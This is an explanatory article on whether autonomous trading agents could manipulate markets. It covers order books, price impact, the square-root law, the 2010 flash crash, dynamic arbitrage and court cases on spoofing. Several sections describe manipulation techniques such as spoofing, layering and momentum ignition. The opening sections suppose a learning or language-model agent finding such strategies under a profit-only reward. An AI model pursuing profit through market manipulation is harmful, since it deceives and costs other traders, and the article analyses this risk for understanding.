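# Market manipulation by autonomous trading agents: fast trading, borrowed money and the controls that stand in the way

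## Order books, borrowed money and trading programs

Market manipulation is trading, or spreading information, to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. Most countries forbid it. An autonomous trading agent is a program that chooses its own orders without a person approving each one. Such a program might manipulate a market by borrowing money, trading very fast, building a large position (the amount of an asset a trader holds or owes at a given moment) and profiting from prices that its own orders have moved. Whether it could do so depends at least as much on how markets ordinarily work as on how clever the program is.

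### What an order does to a price

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers by computer. A trader can send a limit order, which offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better, or a market order, which accepts whatever prices are available right now. A limit order that finds no match waits. The order book is the exchange's list of these unfilled orders, sorted by price. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

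| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 600 |

The spread is the gap between the lowest selling price and the highest buying price, here two cents. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best prices. This book has little depth, with 200 shares at the best price on each side and 1,000 for sale up to $10.05. Two cents on a ten-dollar share is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which is realistic for a smaller American company. The trading firm Virtu (2026) put the median spread in April 2026 at 21.4 basis points for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, and 6.4 for the large companies in the S&P 500.

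Now someone sends a market order to buy 900 shares. The buyer gets 200 at $10.01, 300 at $10.03 and the last 400 at $10.05, and pays $9,031 in all. The best selling price is now $10.05, the best buying price is still $9.99, and the spread has tripled to six cents. Price impact is the change in price caused by a trader's own orders. Here it is four cents if measured by the best selling price, or two cents if measured by the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices.

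At the latest price, $10.05, the 900 shares are worth $9,045, a paper gain of $14. If the buyer sells all 900 with another market order, the waiting buyers pay $1,998, $3,992 and $2,985 for them, or $8,975 in total. This round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no position, has lost $56. That result depends on nobody else reacting, which is a large assumption. If other traders see the price rise and raise their own bids, the loss can become a gain. Still, the example shows why moving a price and making money from it are separate problems. The buyer has also not manipulated anything so far. Every large order moves the price somewhat, and a pension fund that really wants 900 shares would move it just as much. Manipulation also involves creating a false impression, as in spoofing, where traders place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand.

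Real order books work the same way but change much faster. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, rebuilt the order books of the Shenzhen Stock Exchange from the record of every order, trade and cancellation. The lowest-priced sell order and the highest-priced buy order trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Within one 50-millisecond period, the order book for the company CATL changed 22 times. Ordinary investors using a standard trading app see a new snapshot only every three to six seconds, so the book on their screens is usually out of date.

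The single book is also a simplification for the United States, where many exchanges compete and much of the trading happens away from them, for instance when a dealer fills a customer's order itself. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) reports an average of 17.6 billion shares a day, worth $1.1 trillion, with 50.6% of the volume off-exchange. In a market of that size 900 shares are negligible, but a modest order can still matter in a single thinly traded share at a quiet moment.

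Much of the depth in a book comes from market makers, firms that keep both buy and sell orders waiting and hope to earn the spread. In the example, a market maker buys at $9.99, sells at $10.01 and keeps two cents per share. The risk is trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner. If news makes the share worth $10.10, a market maker whose sell order is still waiting at $10.01 loses nine cents on every share it sells. Market makers therefore revise their orders constantly. In frightening moments they ask for a wider spread or leave, which removes the depth that kept price impact small. Market making can still be very profitable. Sen (2026) reported for Reuters that Jane Street, the leading market maker on Wall Street, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025.

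### Who stands to lose

A trader seldom deals with the exchange directly. A broker holds the trader's account and passes orders to the exchange, which matches them. Payment and delivery come later, after one business day for American shares. In the meantime, a clearing house acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that neither side has to worry about the other's solvency. If the trader uses borrowed money, the lender is often the broker, or a bank if the trader is a hedge fund.

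If the trader cannot pay, the broker still owes the clearing house, so it sells whatever is in the account and bears the shortfall. If the shortfall is big enough to make the broker default, the clearing house has to close the broker's positions. It draws first on what that broker had deposited and eventually on a common fund that all its member firms pay into, so competitors can end up paying for one broker's bad customer. The lender usually holds the purchased assets as security and loses money if their price falls faster than it can sell them. An exchange has little money at stake in any one trade unless its group also owns a clearing house, but it risks disputed trades, lost customers and trouble with the regulator.

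These firms therefore have selfish reasons to watch a trader, apart from any law. It is less clear how well self-interest works as a safeguard. The US Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation* lists hedge fund borrowing and the concentration of risk at market intermediaries among the weak points of the financial system.

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader with $3,000 who wants to buy the 900 shares above must borrow about $6,000, which gives a leverage of about three. The $56 loss is then 0.6% of the position but nearly 2% of the trader's own money. Margin is the money or collateral a trader must keep with a lender, broker or clearing house against possible losses. If the margin runs short, the lender can demand more or sell the position. Regulators and exchanges set minimum margins for many kinds of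 account.

Because of price impact, a lender who right after the purchase values the shares at the latest price counts $9,045 of collateral, though selling the shares would bring in $8,975. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the size of the position relative to the depth of the book.

### Fast trading

High-frequency trading is automated trading that sends, changes and cancels orders within fractions of a second and usually holds positions briefly. American regulators had never defined the term when the Congressional Research Service surveyed the subject in *High Frequency Trading*. Japan has a legal definition and a register, which listed 55 firms in June 2025, so its figures are better than most. According to *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), by Japan's Financial Services Agency, registered firms accounted for 32% to 37% of the value traded each month on the Tokyo Stock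 Exchange in the first half of 2025.

Fast firms send about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations. They send only 1% to 2% of market orders, but 80% to 90% of "immediate or cancel" orders, which trade at once at a stated price or lapse. These take waiting orders out of the book much as market orders do, so the low share of market orders doesn't mean that fast firms mostly wait for others to trade with them. The agency classes only about 15% of fast firms' trading value as market making and about 45% as directional, meaning bets on which way a price will go.

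Elsewhere, the share of trading done by fast firms is an estimate. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that public data do not identify these firms' trades. Estimates vary widely with the method used. When the European Union's markets regulator examined 100 stocks in May 2013, its results ranged from 24% to 43% of value traded, as the law firm CMS reports in *ESMA* (2014). The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of roughly 55% of American share volume. A third to a half is a reasonable but very uncertain working figure for large share markets.

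Ibikunle and colleagues also tried to separate the fast firms that supply waiting orders from those that consume them. They trained a statistical model on 2009 Nasdaq records that identified the fast traders, then applied it to 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation rise in fast trading that supplies orders is associated with spreads 28% lower, and the same rise in fast trading that consumes them with spreads 38% higher. The researchers do not present these as clean causal effects. "Fast trading" covers activities with opposite relations to the depth of the order book, so a regulator can learn little about what a firm is doing from its speed alone.

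*Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), published by the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, reports that on Eurex, the company's derivatives market, at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) pass between the release of a piece of market data and the arrival of an order reacting to it, because the exchange's own equipment takes that long. In the most active products, about ten firms react in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so they add less than 43 nanoseconds themselves. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) summarises earlier work by Aquilina and colleagues on the London Stock Exchange, which found that firms race each other to the same outdated order about once a minute in each large stock. A typical race lasts five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second), and the races make up about a fifth of trading volume.

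The faster a trading program reacts, the less analysis it can do before each order. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, sorts the traders on Eurex by reaction time. The fastest use specialised chips that can apply only simple conditions, such as whether a price has crossed a threshold. Firms that run optimised software, which can forecast short-term price moves, aim for reactions of a few microseconds. Everyone else is slower. A program that needs lengthy computation to choose its next order will always react later than the specialised chips.

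### Three kinds of trading program

Most trading programs so far have followed fixed rules that people wrote, such as buying a set number of shares when the price falls below a certain level. The rules can be elaborate and tuned with statistics, but someone chose the strategy and can in principle point to the line of code behind an order. If such a program manipulates a market, someone either intended it or made a mistake.

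Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as profit. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes a common version, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation. After each action, it uses the result to correct the matching entry. One setting determines how much weight a new result has against the old estimate. For example, if later consequences are ignored and new results have a weight of one tenth, a $10 estimate for buying falls to $9.40 after a purchase that earns $4. Another setting determines how often the program tries an action other than the one with the highest estimate, and this experimenting usually tapers off as the estimates improve.

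Goldstein points out that such agents find their own strategies, including ones that the people deploying them would not have foreseen. But people still choose the reward, the information the program receives and the types of orders it can place. If profit is the program's only reward, nothing in its table marks any way of making money as illegitimate.

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools, in this case a trading account. It reads text (instructions, news, prices, the state of the account) and writes text back, some of which other software turns into orders. It need not have learned from trading profits. Its knowledge of markets comes largely from its general training, which includes a great deal of writing about how people have traded and cheated. Its aims come from that training and its user's instructions. It can do things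 that a table of values cannot, such as reading a company's accounts or writing a message to other investors. Some retail brokers now allow such agents, but a model that takes one second to answer is several hundred thousand times slower than the leading firms on Eurex.

A language-model agent could write a fixed-rule program, or set the limits of an existing one, and leave the fast trading to it. An autonomous system could therefore trade quickly even though the model is slow, but separate pieces of software would probably handle the planning and the fast trading.

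### Four requirements

For a program of any of these kinds to borrow, trade fast, move a price and come out ahead, it would need all of the following:

1. **Access to a market.** Someone has to open an account, and a broker or trading venue has to accept orders that no person has approved one by one.
2. **Credit.** Unless its owner is already rich, the agent needs a lender willing to finance a position much larger than the money behind it.
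3. **The power to move a price.** Its orders have to be large relative to the depth of the book, or they have to mislead other traders into moving the price themselves.
4. **A way to take profit before anyone stops it.** The buyer of 900 shares had the market, the money and the price impact, and still lost $56. A profit requires other people to trade at the distorted price, or some further holding whose value depends on it, and it requires them before the broker blocks the account or the lender sells the position. Market rules can get in the way too: in Shenzhen, as Guo and colleagues note, a trader generally cannot resell shares until the day after buying them.

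## How fast trading moves prices

The buyer of 900 shares raised the best selling price from $10.01 to $10.05 by using up the cheaper sell orders. An order can also move the price because of what other traders infer from it. They usually can't see who is buying or why, but they can see the purchases, and the buyer may know something they don't, such as that a takeover bid is about to become public. Anyone who sells at $10.01 before then would miss out on a higher price. A run of purchases therefore leads other traders to raise their prices, even when the buyer has no special information. Some market makers also withdraw their orders for a while, so the next purchase of the same size moves the price further.

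Often only part of the price change lasts. Temporary impact is the part that disappears after the order is complete. If sellers return within a minute and again offer shares at $10.01, all four cents were temporary. Permanent impact is the part that stays, because other traders have changed their minds about what the share is worth. If the best selling price settles at $10.03, two cents were permanent. Nobody can confidently separate the two in a single case, because unrelated news also moves the price.

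Temporary impact is how market makers are paid for trading with impatient buyers and sellers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues draw on earlier work by Hendershott and Seasholes to argue that a market maker will buy from an impatient seller only at a discount to the price it expects later. The price therefore drops while the selling lasts and recovers afterwards. This makes it harder to profit from pushing a price up, because the temporary part of the rise may disappear before the trader has sold.

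### The square-root law

Large investors seldom buy everything at once. They split a big order, which researchers call a metaorder, into many small ones and spread these over minutes, hours or days, so that the order book has time to refill. On average, the impact of a metaorder roughly follows a simple formula:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the total number traded in a day. σ (sigma) is daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Y is a number, usually close to one, that researchers estimate from the data. If Y = 1 and daily volatility is 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. Buying ten times as many shares, or 10% of the day's volume, moves it by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%, which is only about three times as much.

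The formula can also be solved for the purchase needed to move a price by a chosen amount. Raising the price of the same share by 1% takes a purchase equal to a quarter of a day's volume, and raising it by 2% takes a whole day's volume. If $1 billion of the share trades each day, the 1% rise requires buying about $250 million. This is the money needed rather than the cost, because the buyer still owns the shares afterwards. Few traders have that much without borrowing.

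The law describes averages. An impact of 0.2% is a tenth of this share's ordinary daily move, so it can't be seen in any one case, and researchers need very many orders to measure it. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used the record of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that show which orders came from the same trading desk. They treated each unbroken run of market orders in one direction from one desk as a metaorder, and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 such runs. The exchange reassigned the codes in 2015, so they counted the stocks before and after as separate samples, which gave 2,299 in all.

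Price impact is proportional to the quantity traded raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0.5 is a square root, and an exponent of 1 would make impact proportional to quantity. The exponent averaged 0.489 across the samples, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated prices that obeyed the square root exactly, measured in the same way, also gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Nearly all of the deviation from 0.5 is therefore what limited data would produce. Among the 1,293 most active desks, the average exponent was 0.493, with much more scatter.

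Two older theories predict that the exponent differs from stock to stock, depending on how common very large orders are. Sato and Kanazawa found no such correlation. I'm more confident that their result holds for Tokyo than for other exchanges. Also, a run of orders from one desk isn't necessarily one investor's plan.

The evidence from New York is more limited but consistent. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied Apple shares on Nasdaq over 178 trading days. The public data do not show which orders belong together, so Vasaikar reconstructed the metaorders. A square-root relation between order size and price impact fitted clearly better than a proportional or logarithmic one. When Vasaikar randomly shuffled the directions of the trades, the share of orders whose direction matched the price move fell from 86% to 51%, about the level expected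 by chance.

The value of Y is much less certain than the square-root relationship. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842 across stocks but 1.501 across desks, and Vasaikar found 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With these values, buying 10% of a day's volume would move the price by about 0.2% to 0.95%.

There are also many theories about why the law holds but no consensus, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025). *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes Bonart's theory, which assumes that the average impact of a metaorder is about as large as the standard deviation of the price changes. The two can be completely different. If a price goes up one step for heads and down one step for tails, then after 100 tosses it is typically about ten steps (the square root of 100) from where it started,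 but its average change is zero. Bonart's argument also doesn't explain why purchases should push the price up rather than down.

*Diffusive in plain sight*, another paper from 2026, derives the square-root law from different assumptions. In its model, impact is proportional to the rate of trading when that rate is low, and to the square root of the rate when it is higher. Impact also grows with the square root of the time the metaorder takes. In the square-root range, impact therefore depends only on the quantity traded, so buying twice as fast for half as long has the same impact. The formula assumes that the market is working more or less normally, and a trader who buys faster than the order book can refill may leave the range where the formula applies.

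### What the order book reveals about the next price

Order-book imbalance compares the quantity in buy orders with the quantity in sell orders. A common measure subtracts the sell quantity from the buy quantity and divides by the total, which gives a number between −1 and +1. In the example book, there are 200 shares at the best price on each side, so the imbalance is zero. If there were 900 shares to buy and 100 to sell at those prices, it would be +0.8. Buying 100 shares would then raise the best selling price, while lowering the best buying price would require selling 900. Other things being equal, the next price move would therefore be more likely to be upward.

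The orders in the book predict price moves only weakly and briefly, since traders can cancel them before anyone trades with them. False orders can mislead programs that rely on this prediction, because a program reading the book has no direct way to tell whether an order's owner wants to trade.

Order-flow imbalance is a related measure that uses completed trades. It is the quantity that impatient buyers bought over some period minus the quantity that impatient sellers sold. Average price changes are roughly proportional to it, at least while it is small, which looks inconsistent with the square-root law. *The Subtle Interplay* tries to reconcile the two. The square-root law describes the effect of one trader's metaorder, whereas order-flow imbalance nets the trades of the whole market.

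Kirilenko and colleagues show how well fast traders anticipate the next price move. They examined the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. In May 2010 one contract was worth roughly $50,000, and all trading in it took place on a single electronic market. The researchers had records of every trade from 3 to 6 May, with account identifiers, and classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders.

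From 3 to 5 May, these fast traders' accounts made about 34% of all purchases that filled waiting sell orders. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts sold before the lowest selling price rose, and 15% for the first 100 sold at the new price. The researchers had no record of unfilled orders, so they could not establish whether the fast traders were reacting to an imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders or to something else.

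In the second after the fast traders had been net buyers, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick. A tick, the smallest possible price step, was worth $12.50 per contract, so the average gain was only about $2 per contract. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute this gain to good timing and not just to price impact, because the price rose after the fast traders had finished buying.

### Turnover and position

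Speed helps a trader reach an outdated order before others do. It also lets the trader repeat a small gain many times, which produces a lot of activity. A program that buys 100 shares and sells them again a thousand times a day has a turnover of 200,000 shares and ends with no position. A program can also send and cancel orders without any turnover.

Fast accounts in the E-mini market traded far more than they held. They took part in about 34% of the 2.4 million contracts traded daily, or some 820,000, but their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000. This is partly a matter of definition, because Kirilenko and colleagues included an account in this category only if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume. A fast firm that built up large positions would have been in another category. Some very active accounts in other categories did hold larger positions,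 probably because they were selling shares at the same time to offset the risk.

To build a large position, a trader needs others to take the opposite side. On average, about 500 contracts were waiting at the best E-mini prices, and about 99 changed hands each second. Even a trader who took part in every trade would have needed almost 13 minutes to trade 75,000 contracts. Reacting in a microsecond instead of a second would barely shorten that time. A trader that hurries has to accept worse and worse prices, and other traders notice.

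### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a large seller sold quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length. The times below are Eastern.

Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. The E-mini was down 1.8% at 2:00 p.m., according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect an existing holding of shares. It used a program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

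At first, fast traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs also bought the futures, because they were cheaper than the corresponding shares or funds, which the arbitrageurs sold at the same time. Those sales spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

The fast traders soon began to sell as well, often to each other. This raised volume, and the program was set to sell more whenever volume rose. CME Group, which owns the exchange, counted 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40. Nine per cent of volume would have been about 6,600 contracts in the earlier period and about 22,300 in the later one. Much of the extra volume came from traders who did not want to keep the contracts, so it was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb.

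FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' findings for the worst seconds of the crash, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. Fast traders accounted for about 49% of the volume, trading more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. Buy orders waiting in the book had shrunk from about $6 billion that morning to $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts, while the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

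At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling because their buyers had withdrawn too. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, so almost all of the impact had been temporary.

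### The dispute over causes

According to the regulators, the sell program triggered the crash in a market that was already short of buyers. The square-root law suggests how much that shortage mattered. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or 1.5% of a normal day's volume that week. With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, the law gives a fall of about 0.24%. Even a volatility of 5% gives only 0.6%. The E-mini actually fell by about 5% in a few minutes. The law was not meant for such conditions, but the gap is so wide that the size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself.

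Kirilenko and colleagues point to how little risk the intermediaries were willing to carry. While the price was falling, investors cutting their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The fast traders kept their positions within their usual range of about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of the rest, at lower and lower prices.

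It is harder to settle whether the fast traders made the crash worse. A 2014 draft of *The Flash Crash* concludes that they did not cause it but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The published version is more reserved, finding that the relation between the fast traders' positions and prices did not significantly change as the market fell, whereas the market makers' did. It also reports that the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, while prices dropped sharply. Trading as usual could still have made the crash worse if it meant selling quickly into a falling market, but these data cannot show what would have happened without the fast traders.

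Others doubted the role of the sell program. The market-data company Nanex argued that the program had never sent orders that traded immediately against waiting buyers, which would make it an unlikely cause of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund broke down, so arbitrageurs could no longer pass the selling on. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash. American authorities later also blamed spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London.

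Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. That seems right, as long as it isn't taken to mean that all the causes mattered equally. A large sale started the fast part of the decline, and the disappearance of buyers turned it into a crash. The seller's program followed a simple rule that it updated by the minute, so the trader that moved the market most was not especially fast. There is also no sign that it profited from the fall, since it was selling all the way down.

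### A crash in the crypto market

On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrencies crashed after news of a possible additional 100% American tariff on Chinese goods. Share prices fell too, but in crypto liquidity vanished from important exchanges, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026). *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that more than $19 billion of leveraged positions were forcibly closed within 24 hours.

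*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) tracks the effective number of traders supplying the waiting orders, a measure that counts a trader with a very small share of the depth as much less than one. The average token had 8.7 effective suppliers at 18:00 UTC and 2.8 by 21:00, when the largest supplier provided about half of the depth. The effective number was below three for 73% of tokens. An order book with so few effective suppliers can look reasonably deep and still empty as soon as one firm leaves.

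The exchange Hyperliquid then began to close customers' positions itself, an emergency measure used when other customers' losses exceed their collateral. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of such closures that day across 75 coins, concentrated in the five minutes from 21:16. By midnight the average number of effective suppliers had recovered to 6.9. The news, the forced sales and the loss of market depth came within hours of each other, so nobody can say how far the news alone would have lowered prices.

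## When moving a price can be made to pay

A trader who pushes a price up by buying tends to push it down again by selling. The buyer of 900 shares lost $56 that way. Even if some of the rise is permanent, the trader still has to sell, and the sales permanently lower the price. Manipulation is therefore profitable only if something breaks this symmetry between buying and selling.

### Profit from price impact alone

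Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, imagine a trader who has no opinion about where a price is going but knows exactly how it responds to orders. They define a price manipulation as a round trip whose expected profit is positive, meaning that it makes money on average over many attempts, though any single attempt can lose. Later researchers call this dynamic arbitrage, which is a better name because the definition requires neither deception nor a crime.

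One of their examples needs only three trades. A share costs $10, and in the morning each share the trader buys raises the price by $1, so the trader pays $11 for the first share and $12 for the second. By the afternoon the market is so deep that sales don't move the price, and the trader sells both shares at $12, for a gain of $1. The profit comes entirely from the change in depth, because if the market had stayed as thin as in the morning, the sales would have brought in $11 and $10, for a loss of $2.

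If depth never changes, order size can create a similar opportunity. If small orders move the price more per share than large ones do, a trader could buy in many small orders and sell in a few large ones, leaving the price higher than at the start. Huberman and Stanzl prove that permanent impact rules this out only if it is proportional to the quantity traded. Otherwise, the gain from a long enough series of trades grows faster than the cost of making them. Temporary impact can take many other forms.

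The square-root law seems to violate this condition, since impact grows more slowly than the quantity traded. If all of that impact were permanent and depth were constant, traders could easily profit from moving prices in every share market. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that researchers who report such curves may be wrong about one of those assumptions. Some later models keep the square-root law and still rule out dynamic arbitrage by letting much of the impact fade after trading stops.

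### A worked round trip

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a learning program would discover profitable round trips. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and its prices and quantities have no units. A trader who buys a quantity *v* pays 0.0003 × *v* above the current price (the temporary impact), and the price then rises permanently by 0.0001 × *v*^δ. Sales have the opposite effects, and random noise also moves the price.

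Suppose the trader has 21 steps, buys 0.239 units in each of the first 15, and sells about 0.597 units in each of the other six. Whether this pays depends on the exponent δ (delta):

| Exponent of permanent impact | Rise from buying | Fall from selling | Gain before temporary impact | Cost of temporary impact | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.00015 | 0.00090 | −0.00075 |
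| 0.5 (square root) | 0.00073 | 0.00046 | 0.00071 | 0.00090 | −0.00019 |
| 0.1 (strongly concave) | 0.00130 | 0.00057 | 0.00163 | 0.00090 | +0.00073 |

With linear impact, the sales lower the price by exactly as much as the purchases raised it. The trader gains 0.00015 only because each order in the model trades before its own permanent impact takes effect, and the temporary impact costs six times that amount. With an exponent of 0.1, the size of an order hardly affects how far it moves the price. Each sale is two and a half times as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 10% further. The fifteen purchases therefore raise the price much more than the six sales lower it, and the trader makes a profit.

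An exponent of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations below the average that Sato and Kanazawa found for Tokyo stocks. The comparison is rough, because they measured the total impact of whole metaorders, while the model's exponent applies only to the permanent part. With an exponent of 0.5, the same 21 orders lose money. Smaller orders in the same pattern would still make a profit in the model, because temporary costs shrink faster than the price changes, but the profit would be at most about 0.00004. The model leaves out the spread and fees, either of which could easily eliminate that profit.

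Even the gain of 0.00073 is tiny beside ordinary price movements. Tsaknaki and colleagues based one of their volatility settings on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that setting, the result of this round trip has a standard deviation of about 0.16, more than 200 times the expected gain. The trader would have to repeat it roughly 190,000 times, with the market responding in the same way each time, before the average profit was two standard errors above zero. When Tsaknaki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at this volatility, even strategies they had calculated with full knowledge of the model made no statistically significant profit, although they did at about an eighth of that volatility.

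Dynamic arbitrage is possible in principle, but it looks like a poor source of profit. The manipulators in court records mostly relied on other people's mistakes or on a second market.

### False orders

A spoofer who wants to sell at a high price places large false buy orders. The order-book imbalance rises, and traders who use it to predict the next price raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the false orders. Because those orders never traded, the spoofer has no purchases to resell, and the misled traders have paid the higher price. The main trading risk is that somebody accepts a false order before the spoofer cancels it.

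Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places several false orders at different prices to make one side of the order book look deep. Quote stuffing means flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations so that other traders' systems slow down or their picture of the market becomes unreliable. Cancelling orders is legal, and market makers do it constantly, so a court has to establish what the trader intended when placing the order.

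Gu, Wang and colleagues report in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* that on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, Navinder Sarao placed sell orders for E-mini futures worth $200 million and changed or cancelled them 19,000 times. According to the American authorities, he made about $879,000 that day and had switched off his layering program by about 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have made the order book more lopsided beforehand, but the program was already off when the remaining buyers disappeared.

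Gu and colleagues put Sarao's profit at $40 million, which is closer to his total trading profit over several years than to what he made from spoofing. In 2016 he pleaded guilty in the United States to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up $12.9 million of illegal gains. He also accepted a civil penalty of $25.7 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them with other cases.

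In the largest spoofing case, JPMorgan agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million to settle American investigations into its trading of precious metals and Treasury futures. The CFTC found that between 2008 and 2016 the bank's traders, including the heads of both desks, had placed hundreds of thousands of orders that they intended to cancel. The $920 million included $172 million of the bank's gains and $312 million in compensation for other traders' losses, and most of the rest was fines. The Justice Department also charged the bank with wire fraud but deferred the prosecution. In 2022 a jury convicted two of the metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, and a judge later sentenced Smith to two years in prison and Nowak to a year and a day.

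Judging by these sums, spoofing usually seems to earn a little at a time. JPMorgan's $172 million averages roughly $20 million a year for two desks at one of the world's biggest banks. Neither case required a sophisticated program, let alone one that devised its own strategy, and Smith and Nowak entered their orders by hand.

### What limits spoofing

Real market data doesn't mark which orders are false, so simulations are useful for finding out when spoofing works. Gu and colleagues built nine artificial markets that differed in how closely a market maker packed its orders around the asset's estimated value. Twelve of the ordinary traders used recent orders and trades to set their prices, and twelve ignored the order book. Ordinary traders dealt in single units, while the spoofer offered one unit for sale and displayed a false order to buy 200. The researchers averaged their results over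 40,000 runs.

The spoofer made money in all nine markets, but much less where the market maker's orders were dense and close to the estimated value. When the researchers tuned the spoofer's selling price to each market, the most profitable price was 10 ticks above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. Traders who studied the order book lost money to the tuned spoofer, while those who ignored the book gained because they sometimes sold at the inflated prices too.

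Gu and colleagues give two reasons why liquidity protected the market. First, traders could also see the market maker's sell orders, which partly offset the false impression of demand. Second, those orders were priced below the spoofer's sell order, so buyers took them first. To sell anything, the spoofer had to lower its price and accept a smaller profit.

Speed helped the spoofer, particularly in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that returned every 50 time steps on average earned 34.5% more than one that returned about every 167 steps. In the least liquid market, it earned only 12.6% more. A slow spoofer leaves its false orders exposed for longer, so other traders accept more of them and it acquires a position it was trying to avoid.

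The simulated markets make spoofing easier in that nobody fines the spoofer or closes its account. But they also make it harder, because the market maker always knows the current estimate of the asset's value and never leaves, whereas real market makers withdrew in May 2010 and October 2025. Findings on liquidity also differ. Gu and colleagues note that an earlier simulation by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that liquidity favours spoofing, since the manipulator's genuine orders trade sooner. The two results are partly compatible, because Gu and colleagues' spoofer did sell more units in deep markets but earned less on each.

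Studies of real orders suggest that spoofing can be profitable. Lee, Eom and Park examined Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts and found that spoofers earned substantial extra profits and tended to choose smaller, more volatile companies. Wang found evidence of profitable spoofing in a Taiwanese market for index futures. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang used Nasdaq data to calculate how much spoofing would be worthwhile for a trader who might have to pay a penalty. Their framework treats the expected penalty as a cost, so enforcement can make an otherwise profitable strategy unprofitable. However, order records don't show traders' intentions, so researchers have to infer which orders were false, and their profit estimates depend on how they do it.

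### Buyers who follow the trend

Some traders buy because a price has risen. A manipulator can try to start a rise by buying, wait for these trend followers to continue it, and then sell to them. The purchases are real, so the order book contains nothing false, but they are meant to deceive other traders into thinking there is a reason for the rise. Regulators call this momentum ignition when a trader does it with a quick burst of orders aimed at other programs.

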